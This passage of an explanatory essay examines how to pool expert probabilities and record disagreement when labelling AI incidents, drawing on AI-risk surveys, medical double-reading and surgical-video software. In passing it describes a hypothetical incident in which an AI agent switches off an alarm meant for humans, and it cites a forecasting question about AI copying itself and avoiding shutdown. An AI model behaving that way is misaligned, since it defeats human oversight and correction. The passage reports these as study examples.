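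That argument is weaker when nobody will ever score the forecasts. An expert who writes 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent faces no penalty, yet cuts the pooled answer to a quarter of what it would have been. An answer of exactly zero makes the pool zero, unless another expert answers 100 per cent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the pool is then undefined.

The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether the organisation merges the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose investigators find a log that every expert considers ten times as likely if the event was truly dangerous as if it was not. Each expert's odds rise tenfold, and so do the pooled odds. The order doesn't affect the median here either, but it does affect the mean. Updating the merged 8.2 per cent gives 47 per cent, while updating the experts first and then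 averaging gives 29 per cent. A defender of the mean can reply that the log is also evidence about which experts to trust. Those who thought catastrophe more likely also gave the log a higher probability, and if the experts are reweighted in proportion to that probability, the weighted mean is 47 per cent too.

Forecasters often *extremise*, which means multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than 1. They do this because if experts hold separate evidence pointing the same way, the group should be more confident than its typical member. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites two studies from 2014 in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It is risky for rare events, because the experts may all have started low from the shared knowledge that catastrophes are rare, rather than from separate evidence. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 would still reduce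 the five experts' 1.4 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

The mean seems the best default of the three for escalation, provided the organisation checks whether one person's habits largely determine it. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Severity ratings raise the same problem, because an expert who rates a risk "3 out of 5" may be summarising a wide range of possible outcomes. Suppose two experts each spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The first gives 5, 15, 60, 20 and 0 points, and the second gives 25, 15, 20, 20 and 20. Both distributions have a mean severity of 2.95, but the first expert rules out a catastrophe and the second gives it a 20 per cent chance.

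Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this way of asking in a *Delphi study*, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, the first in September 2025 and the other two in October and November. For the severity questions, each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

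"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or harm on the scale of a civilisation to something less tangible, such as democracy. If organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity when no measures are added:

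| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

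The severity scores are nearly identical, while the probabilities of catastrophe range from 13 to 22 per cent. Saeri and colleagues found the same pattern among individual experts. Median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record on which to base an estimate, such as misaligned AI, than about risks like cybercrime. Merging only the scores for expected harm would have made the experts appear to largely agree.

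The published probabilities are means, which matters when the experts disagree this much. If four fifths of the experts gave a risk a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and one fifth gave it 45 per cent, the mean would be 10.6 per cent and the risk would count among the 18, although most of the experts thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and 10 per cent as a reference level for comparison. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, makes the stronger claim that the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability.

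The figures depend on the definition too. The researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from the $10 billion used in pilot tests because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They also warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely. The 18 risks may share causes, and nobody asked the experts about them jointly.

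### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters stay apart

A Delphi study reveals disagreement in the tails but may not reduce it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

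Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The researchers considered four explanations:

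- **Poor engagement or misunderstanding.** They found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.
- **Different expectations for the next few years.** These explained little. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.
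- **Different expectations for the long term.** These mattered much more. Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.
- **Different worldviews.** The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

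The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Part of the gap over this century was therefore about timing and about which outcomes count, and answers to a yes-or-no question about catastrophe would not have shown either difference.

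A group like this also shows how little a merged number can mean. Suppose all 11 members of each side had given their side's final median. The mean would be 10 per cent and the geometric mean of odds 1.7 per cent, though no member would believe either figure. The median could be any value between the two sides' figures. One more sceptic would make it 0.12 per cent and one more concerned expert would make it 20 per cent, so the result would depend on who was invited.

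### Newer forecasts from experts and models

The institute now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed on their best guesses, they would still have considerable uncertainty to report.

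In the survey of May and June 2026, a catastrophe meant the death within five years of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause one, conditional on how fast the technology advances before 2030. The unconditional figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

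| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Conditional questions separate disagreement about how fast progress will be from disagreement about the risk at each pace, which a single overall probability combines. Two experts might accept the same figures for slow and rapid progress and still give different overall answers because they expect different rates of progress. The experts' written reasons showed another source of disagreement, as some experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any event could kill a tenth of humanity.

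Probability estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. When the question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70. The panel's 0.3 per cent by 2030 is not directly comparable with the Delphi study's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, because the Delphi threshold was far lower and the Delphi researchers reported means while the institute reported medians. The published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if both had asked the same question and used the same average.

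The institute also merges forecasts from four leading language models by taking their median, which gave a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The median of four forecasts is halfway between the middle two, so the mean must be a little over 5 per cent. The mean is below the median here because the outlier is the lowest forecast.

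### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Some experts give far smaller numbers than any of these, often after a detailed calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such numbers at face value. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, the calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument holds. The full probability is

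P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure and almost all of the total risk.

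It is reasonable to assume that experts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle accelerator, which used about 30 steps of reasoning to put one danger below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 per cent. Two other researchers found a gap in the safety case after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the danger was even lower, which shows that a flawed argument for safety doesn't make the danger real.

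Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument can raise a risk estimate close to zero much more than lower it, because there is hardly any room below the estimate. This is their reply to the objection that doubt could lower the risk as easily as raise it. For the same reason, doubt lowers estimates close to 100 per cent and makes little difference to moderate ones. A correction of 0.001 percentage points would double a risk of 0.001 per cent, but would raise a risk of 10 per cent only to 10.001 per cent.

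This means tiny estimates need correcting before they are pooled, especially when the pool is the geometric mean of odds. If one of the two lowest experts on the five-person panel had said one in a billion instead of 0.1 per cent, the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 1.4 to 0.09 per cent. If that answer had first been raised to one in a million, the pool would have been 0.3 per cent. The arithmetic mean would have been 8.2 per cent in all three cases.

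Whether the experts have separate arguments also matters. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Five experts who rely on the same calculation provide almost no more evidence than one, however firmly they agree.

The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. An expert can use a colleague's estimate for it. Suppose a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent admits a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and would in that case accept the concerned group's 20 per cent. The sceptic's probability then rises to 2.1 per cent. If a concerned expert makes the same concession, 20 per cent falls to 18. Both move by about two percentage points, but the sceptic's estimate changes much more in relative terms.

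### Where the argument would prove too much

If the argument were used this way, anyone could raise a low estimate by asserting a high one. It could also count the same doubt twice, since an expert who says 0.1 per cent may already have allowed for being wrong. The correction is appropriate for estimates that come from an explicit argument and leave out the chance that that argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their argument might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that where no plausible mechanism exists, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They add that even if their own method had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

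The pencil answer works for choices between two actions, but a label doesn't compare actions. Suppose an organisation gave every event at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, because its experts might be mistaken. About 1,000 AI-related events enter the OECD monitor on an average day, or 365,000 a year. At one in a million each, they would be expected to cause a catastrophe about once every three years. That is much too high, even though the minimum seems negligible for a single report.

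For familiar kinds of report, the long record of similar events that did not lead to catastrophe justifies very low estimates of its probability, even if each expert's reasoning is fallible. An unprecedented event has no such record, so if one expert can describe a plausible path from it to catastrophe, a colleague's estimate of one in a billion should carry little weight unless the colleague can show which step would fail.

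## Disputed incidents: what a single label hides and how to record it

A *disputed incident* is a report on which at least one rater voted against the merged label. The merged label doesn't show that the experts disagreed, and unless the record shows it elsewhere, nobody can ask a colleague which step would fail.

### What a two-of-three vote discards

In the running example, a report with no yes votes has a 0.03 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance is 1.4 per cent with one yes vote, 38 per cent with two and 97 per cent with three. A majority vote reduces these four groups to two. Judged by the label alone, a report labelled "incident" has a 52 per cent chance of being genuine, and any other report has a 0.2 per cent chance.

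A report with one yes vote is about 44 times as likely to be genuine as a report with none, but majority voting gives both the same label. The majority misses 22 genuine incidents, and 19 of them received a yes vote from one rater, so the organisation already has votes that point to them.

### Is one vote enough to escalate?

Of the 1,359 reports with exactly one yes vote, 1,340 are ordinary and 19 are genuine incidents. Sending them all to another reviewer is worthwhile if missing an incident is more than about 71 times as bad as a needless review, the same ratio as for a one-vote threshold. At ten minutes per report, the work would take one person about 227 hours, or 12 hours per genuine incident, which is little time for an event that might injure many people.

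The calculation assumes that the extra reviewer is always right. A fourth expert with the same error rates as the others would recognise only 13 of the 19 incidents and would wrongly flag 67 ordinary reports. A miss would then have to be about 101 times as bad as a needless review, even without counting the harm from those 67 false alarms.

Another objection to escalating on one vote is the prevalence effect. With only 1 genuine report in 72, the extra reviewer may become too reluctant to say yes. If the reviewer's sensitivity fell to 40 per cent, the review would find 8 incidents and the ratio would rise to about 177.

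An organisation with time for 200 extra reviews should start with the 115 reports that have two yes votes, because 71 of them are false alarms that a review could remove. If it chose lone votes at random for the other 85 reviews, it would reach about one genuine incident. It would do better to choose lone votes from a specialist who rarely raises false alarms, or those where the rater describes a specific danger.

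In Norwegian breast screening, for example, one radiologist's vote is enough to escalate a case. Two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women for two years after screening.

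For 35,818 of the women, only one of the two radiologists had flagged a concern. After discussion, 8,810 of these women were recalled and 27,008 were not. The recalls led to 697 cancer diagnoses, which is one for every 51 discussions and 23 per cent of all the cancers that the screening found. A rule that required both radiologists to flag a concern would have missed these 697 cancers at that screening.

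Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found that readers in London had disagreed about 57 of 670 cancers, or 8.5 per cent. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, counted 40 cancers among 815 women whose conflicting readings were discussed at a unit in Northern Ireland, or about one for every 20 women.

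In the Norwegian data, a dispute also remained informative after a panel had settled it. Women whose cases the radiologists discussed and dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before their next screening, compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged. In nine in ten of the dismissed cases, only one of the two radiologists had raised a flag. Deleting that flag after the discussion would have removed a useful warning.

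On the other hand, the cancers that only one radiologist flagged were smaller (a median of 11 millimetres, compared with 14) and had spread to the lymph nodes less often. Radiologists who flag a cancer alone may be finding it earlier, but they may also be finding less dangerous cancers. Doctors can also settle a disagreement with a biopsy, while an incident database usually has nothing comparable. The screening results support a quick second look after one vote, but they are much weaker support for alerting a government.

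### When the error is declaring safety

Automated systems can also go wrong on disputed cases when developers control only the systems' average error, as a study of gallbladder surgery shows. Surgeons occasionally injure the bile duct during keyhole gallbladder removal, usually because they misidentify the anatomy. Guidelines therefore ask them to establish a *critical view of safety* before they apply the first clip. One of its three criteria is that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

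In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that analyzes the video and either confirms the view or asks the surgeon to keep checking. The dangerous error is to confirm a view that the surgeon hasn't achieved. A yes vote therefore means "safe" in this study, but "incident" in the running example.

The videos came from 54 institutions in 24 countries and showed the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. The majority judged the view insufficient in 495 of the 700 videos used for development. In 135 of those 495 (27 per cent), one of the three experts judged it sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call these 135 videos disputed.

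Their software scores the video every second and confirms the view once the score has stayed above a threshold for three seconds. The standard method sets the threshold so that the software wrongly confirms about 10 per cent of insufficient videos on average. Xiang and colleagues compared this threshold with a stricter one. To set it, they started from the strictest possible value and relaxed it for as long as the development data gave 90 per cent confidence that the software would wrongly confirm at most 10 per cent of the videos in every protected group. The protected groups were all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and those from particular countries and equipment makers. They set the same limit on how often the software confirmed sufficient videos before the experts could see the view.

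The table shows what happened on 300 new videos:

| Test videos | Number | Confirmed, standard threshold | Confirmed, protective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, no expert judged them sufficient | 199 | 17 (9%) | 5 (3%) |
| Insufficient, disputed | 39 | 8 (21%) | 2 (5%) |
| Sufficient, confirmed in time | 62 | 22 (35%) | 6 (10%) |

The standard threshold wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos (10.5 per cent), almost exactly the intended average. But the rate was 21 per cent for disputed videos. The protective threshold reduced that to 5 per cent, but it also confirmed far fewer sufficient videos in time.

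Xiang and colleagues fixed their code, thresholds and main comparisons before they downloaded the test labels, which makes the result more credible, although no outside party recorded the date. The samples are small, so the 95 per cent interval around the 21 per cent runs from 9 to 37, and the true rate under the protective threshold could be as high as 15 per cent. A simpler rule, which protects the same groups only on average, also confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos and confirmed 11 of the 62 sufficient ones in time. Part of the drop in timely confirmations under the protective threshold therefore comes from the extra assurance it provides. With either threshold in the table, about half of all confirmations were wrong, so surgeons could not rely on this software.

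### Why a better recogniser can be less safe

Xiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, errors concentrate on disputed cases. Suppose each panel of three is drawn at random from a pool of 20 experts. If 10 of the 20 would accept a video, a panel rejects it half the time, and in 79 per cent of those rejections one member dissents. If only 2 of the 20 would accept it, nearly every panel rejects it, and one member dissents in 27 per cent of the rejections. A dissenting vote is therefore a sign that more experts in the pool would accept the video.

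Software that predicts expert opinion well will give higher scores to videos that more experts support. When a limit on the average error allows the software to confirm some videos wrongly, it will confirm the highest-scoring insufficient ones, which are disproportionately the disputed videos.

Let Q be the number of experts in the pool who would accept a video. The theorem applies to rules that use only the video and have the same average rate of wrong confirmations. Among these, the rule that confirms the videos with the highest Q recognises the largest possible share of sufficient videos. It also wrongly confirms the largest possible share of disputed videos, because a higher Q raises both the chance that a panel accepts the video and the chance that a panel is split if it rejects the video.

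A simple identity shows the trade-off:

disputed rate = (overall rate − (1 − π) × clear rate) / π

Here π is the share of insufficient videos that are disputed, and the clear rate is the rate of wrong confirmations on videos that no expert accepted. If π is 0.27 and the overall rate stays at 10 per cent, halving the clear rate from 6 to 3 per cent raises the disputed rate from 21 to 29 per cent.

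According to a second theorem, the disputed rate rises as the software's predictions become less noisy. The evidence for this is weaker. Across 11 versions of the software, more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos (a rank correlation of 0.89), but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, a less accurate version wrongly confirmed 12 disputed videos, compared with 8 for the main version. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only versions that differ by added noise.

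### Is the panel or the software wrong?

The software may be right about some disputed videos. If 12 of 20 experts would accept a video but the panel happens to include two who would not, software that confirms the video is scored as wrong even though its answer matches that of most experts.

Xiang and colleagues reply that a surgeon should be able to expect an independent panel to uphold a confirmation. They estimate that a new panel would reject 57 per cent of the disputed videos confirmed by software about as accurate as theirs. If the software predicted expert opinion perfectly, the panel would reject 39 per cent of the disputed videos it confirmed, and a majority of the whole expert pool would reject only 23 per cent. The objection therefore gets stronger as the software improves. These estimates depend on a statistical model, and three votes per video are too few to check it. Without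 the model, the share of disputed videos that a majority of the pool would reject could be anywhere from 38 to 100 per cent, though larger panels would narrow that range.

The assumption of random panels is also approximate. A computer system assigned the experts, but the organisers do not describe its choices as random. The theorem treats each expert's vote as a whole, whereas the official labels use a separate majority for each criterion. Xiang and colleagues extend the result to a fixed panel whose members differ in strictness, but not to random panels of such members. The data do not record injuries, so the study measures agreement with experts, not harm to patients.

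The study also does not cover cases where only one of three experts sees a problem. In 90 of the development videos, two experts accepted the view and one did not. The official label for these videos is "sufficient", so the study counts confirming them as a success. A disputed video corresponds to a report that two of three experts call an incident, and wrongly confirming the video corresponds to wrongly dismissing the report.

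An incident database could use the same method for software that dismisses reports automatically. It would need the individual votes, because disputed cases can't be identified from merged labels alone. It would also need at least 22 examples from a group to show with 90 per cent confidence that the software wrongly dismisses at most 10 per cent of that group. A limit of 5 per cent requires at least 45 examples, and a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 230. The running example has 115 reports with two yes votes, which is enough for the 5 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit. Since 71 of those 115 are ordinary reports, some dismissals counted as wrong would be correct.

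### How to record a disagreement

The most compact option is a *soft label*, which records the share of votes or a probability instead of a single yes or no. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that a two-to-one vote among medical experts carries different information from a unanimous one, and that majority voting discards this difference.

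When incidents are rare, the share of raters who vote yes is a poor estimate of the probability that a report is genuine. In the running example, a report with one yes vote out of three would get a soft label of 0.33, but its probability of being genuine is 0.014. Adding up the vote shares of all 10,000 reports would give 565 incidents, compared with 150 by majority vote and 100 in reality. An organisation should therefore store the vote counts, and add a probability only if it has estimated how often its raters err.

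A soft label also doesn't show who dissented. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail that a project can publish: the merged label, the distribution of votes, each rater's votes under a pseudonym, and those votes with information about the rater's background. The paper compares individual annotators with the majority on eight tasks about emotion, sentiment and hate speech. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Some of them may have been careless, but checking this requires records for each annotator.

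Here is how an organisation might record the water-utility case in which the experts agree on the facts but hold different views of danger:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Merged label | Not a serious incident (1 yes, 2 no) |
| AI researcher | Yes: an agent that turns off an alarm meant for humans is an early sign of lost control |
| Water engineer | No: an ordinary fault with an ordinary fix |
| Lawyer | No: agrees with the engineer |
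| Dispute flag | One yes vote; the experts differ about danger, not facts |
| Fact that could change a vote | Whether the utility had let the agent silence alarms |

The recorded reasons help show why experts disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examined labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that with three annotators it could not tell whether they disagreed because they applied different standards or because one of them misread the post.

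The AI Incident Database already keeps some of this information on its separate pages for individual annotators. Two CSET annotators independently classify each incident under the CSET harm taxonomy. They can answer "maybe" to many questions and add notes explaining their answers. The labels go through peer review before publication, so the published versions may differ from the annotators' first ones.

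A dispute flag is the option that takes the least work. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a jury of three AI models that decides by majority and adds an uncertainty marker to every two-to-one result. For rare incidents, the flag should include the vote count, because a plain "disputed" marker in the running example would cover both 1,359 reports that are almost certainly ordinary and 115 that are close to even odds.

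Finally, an organisation can publish its incident count at every vote threshold. If the count rises from one year to the next whether an incident needs one, two or three votes, readers can be more confident that the trend doesn't depend on the organisation's choice of threshold.

### Training software on unmerged labels

Individual votes are also useful for training software. Suppose that 70 per cent of experts would call a certain kind of report an incident. The majority vote of a nine-expert panel will label such a report an incident about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of a very large panel will almost always do so. Software trained on those majority labels learns to assign a probability of 90 per cent or more, although the experts are split 70 to 30.

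*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this effect mathematically. In its model, m people label each item, and the software fits a logistic curve, which turns a weighted sum of an item's features into a probability. If the curve correctly describes how people label, the variance of the fitted classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/m with all the labels, but only 1/√m with majority labels. Going from one labeller to nine cuts the variance to about a ninth with all the labels and about a third with majority labels. Training on majority labels also makes the software overconfident, by a factor that grows with √m.

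The advantage can disappear if the curve is wrong or the labellers differ in skill. In the worst case, adding labellers then doesn't reduce the variance at all when the software uses every label, though it still does so at the slower rate with majority labels. Cheng and colleagues show that estimating each labeller's reliability can restore the faster rate, but reliability is hard to estimate when incidents are rare. Their model also assumes that every labeller is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, which isn't true of cautious raters when they see a genuine incident.

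Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Cheng and colleagues trained software to distinguish two species of blue bird in 108 photographs with 39 labels each. The software made fewer errors and was better calibrated when it learned from all the labels. On a larger set of everyday images, the method hardly mattered, because more than 80 per cent of the images had unanimous labels. When they kept only the 441 images on which labellers disagreed most, learning from all the labels was again better.

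Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but barely changed it on judgments of politeness and on ambiguous images. On all three, soft labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' votes. The published results show that this distance fell by 13, 16 and 32 per cent, so the average of 32 per cent in the paper's summary appears too high. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also reports accuracy gains of 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a dataset of ambiguous images.

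These datasets had between about 7 and 100 votes per item, far more than most expert panels can supply. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested smaller numbers of votes on images of everyday objects. With 5 or 10 votes per image, software predicted the full range of opinion slightly better when it was shown one person's vote at a time than when it was shown a soft label. The differences were consistent but rested on five repetitions, and the paper did not test three votes per image.

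Unmerged labels can also change which software looks best. Lionetti and colleagues scored four image-recognition models on medical tasks, first against merged labels and then against the experts' average ratings. The top model changed on several tasks, and when they resampled the experts' answers, the rankings were more stable with average ratings.

Disputed cases still need protection when someone sets a threshold. Xiang and colleagues trained their software on soft labels, the share of experts who accepted each criterion, but at the standard threshold it wrongly confirmed too many disputed videos.

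### Can several labels be right?

Some researchers argue that many items have no single correct label. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that projects manufacture "ground truth" by choosing the workers, instructions and merging rules. Workers on labelling platforms may agree partly because they lose pay for departing from the expected answer. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their votes.

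Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take a more moderate position, in which the meaning of a disagreement depends on the type of question. If a question concerns something anyone can observe, disagreement is a mistake. Other questions ask people to recognise a pattern that instructions can describe but not fully define. A third type requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and here Kraus and Kroll expect reasonable people to differ. They add that even subjective questions attract some careless answers, so it would be wrong to treat every vote as equally valid.

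The water-utility case contains all three. Anyone could observe whether the agent switched off the alarm, and the organisation could define "serious disruption" more precisely. But whether the event is an early warning depends partly on each expert's outlook, as did the psychiatrists' conflicting judgments about what a safe chatbot must say.

Sharper definitions can also lead raters to agree on categories that don't match ordinary judgment. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote such detailed rules for rating television violence that their raters agreed closely, but placed a show of funny home videos in the same category as an action crime series. Experts labelling incidents could similarly agree closely by using a definition of "serious" that few other people would recognise.

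Treating the votes themselves as the truth makes more sense for offensive language than for danger. The share of readers who find a joke offensive is a fact about the joke's effect. But when a third of experts think an agent could have caused a disaster, they may be right or wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. Their vote share measures expert opinion, which is only indirect evidence about the event. Value judgments are different, since experts who agree on a probability can still reasonably use different cutoffs.

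When experts disagree because their values differ, keeping several complete standards can be better than averaging them. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, builds a separate automated profile from each of six practitioners' judgments and compares a system's replies with every profile. A result such as "acceptable under four of six profiles" is more informative than an average score, though six people cannot represent a whole profession.

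Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had identifiable rules for judging unsafe some content that the majority called safe. They suggest a more cautious approach that adds each group's rules to the majority's model, which would then flag everything that any group considers harmful. This resembles a one-vote threshold applied to groups and would raise false alarms for the same reason.

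### Privacy, cost and decisions that need an answer

Publishing individual votes can expose the people who cast them. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) acknowledges this concern for software that imitates individual annotators, and notes that a larger pool of annotators can reduce the risk. It used 5,002 annotators, and a panel of three safety experts offers much less anonymity. Colleagues may recognise the only water engineer from her reasons, and a company may resent the person who called its product dangerous.

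Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels anonymously where possible. Lionetti and colleagues accept vote shares as a fallback. A safety organisation could publish the vote counts and a summary of the reasons, and let approved researchers see each rater's record under a pseudonym. Whatever it publishes, it should keep the full record privately, because it cannot reconstruct deleted votes if it later decides to release them.

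Storing votes that raters have already cast takes almost no effort, but studying individual raters properly requires more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking how each rater behaves across items increased the ideal number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. No panel of specialists could provide that many readers for every incident report.

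One way to save money is to assign extra raters only to the reports most likely to divide them, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes. Its models predicted disagreement moderately well, but often underestimated it on items that split people into opposing camps. For rare incidents, it seems safer to give extra raters the reports on which the first raters disagreed, plus a random sample of the unanimous ones, than to rely on a prediction.

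An organisation that keeps the experts' individual votes can still decide whether to send an alert, because it can apply separate thresholds to the same votes for reviews, alerts and statistics. Cheng and colleagues note that anyone can merge labels later. If the organisation publishes several totals, advocates can pick the one they like, so it should announce its main threshold before it counts.

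### A model results table

The running example's results could look like the table below. The middle columns assume the error rates are known, so a real organisation would have to give ranges. It should also reread a random sample of the reports that nobody flagged, although a modest sample gives only weak reassurance. If it reread 500 and found no incidents, there could still be about 50 incidents among all 8,491 unflagged reports.

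| Yes votes | Reports | Expected genuine incidents | Probability that a report is genuine | Majority label | Disputed? | Total if this many votes are enough | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,491 | 3 | 0.03% | No | No | – | Reread a random sample |
| 1 | 1,359 | 19 | 1.4% | No | Yes | 1,509 | Review again if a miss costs more than 71 needless reviews |
| 2 | 115 | 44 | 38% | Yes | Yes | 150 | Alert, and ask another expert to review |
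| 3 | 36 | 34 | 97% | Yes | No | 36 | Alert |

(Rounding makes some totals differ by one.)
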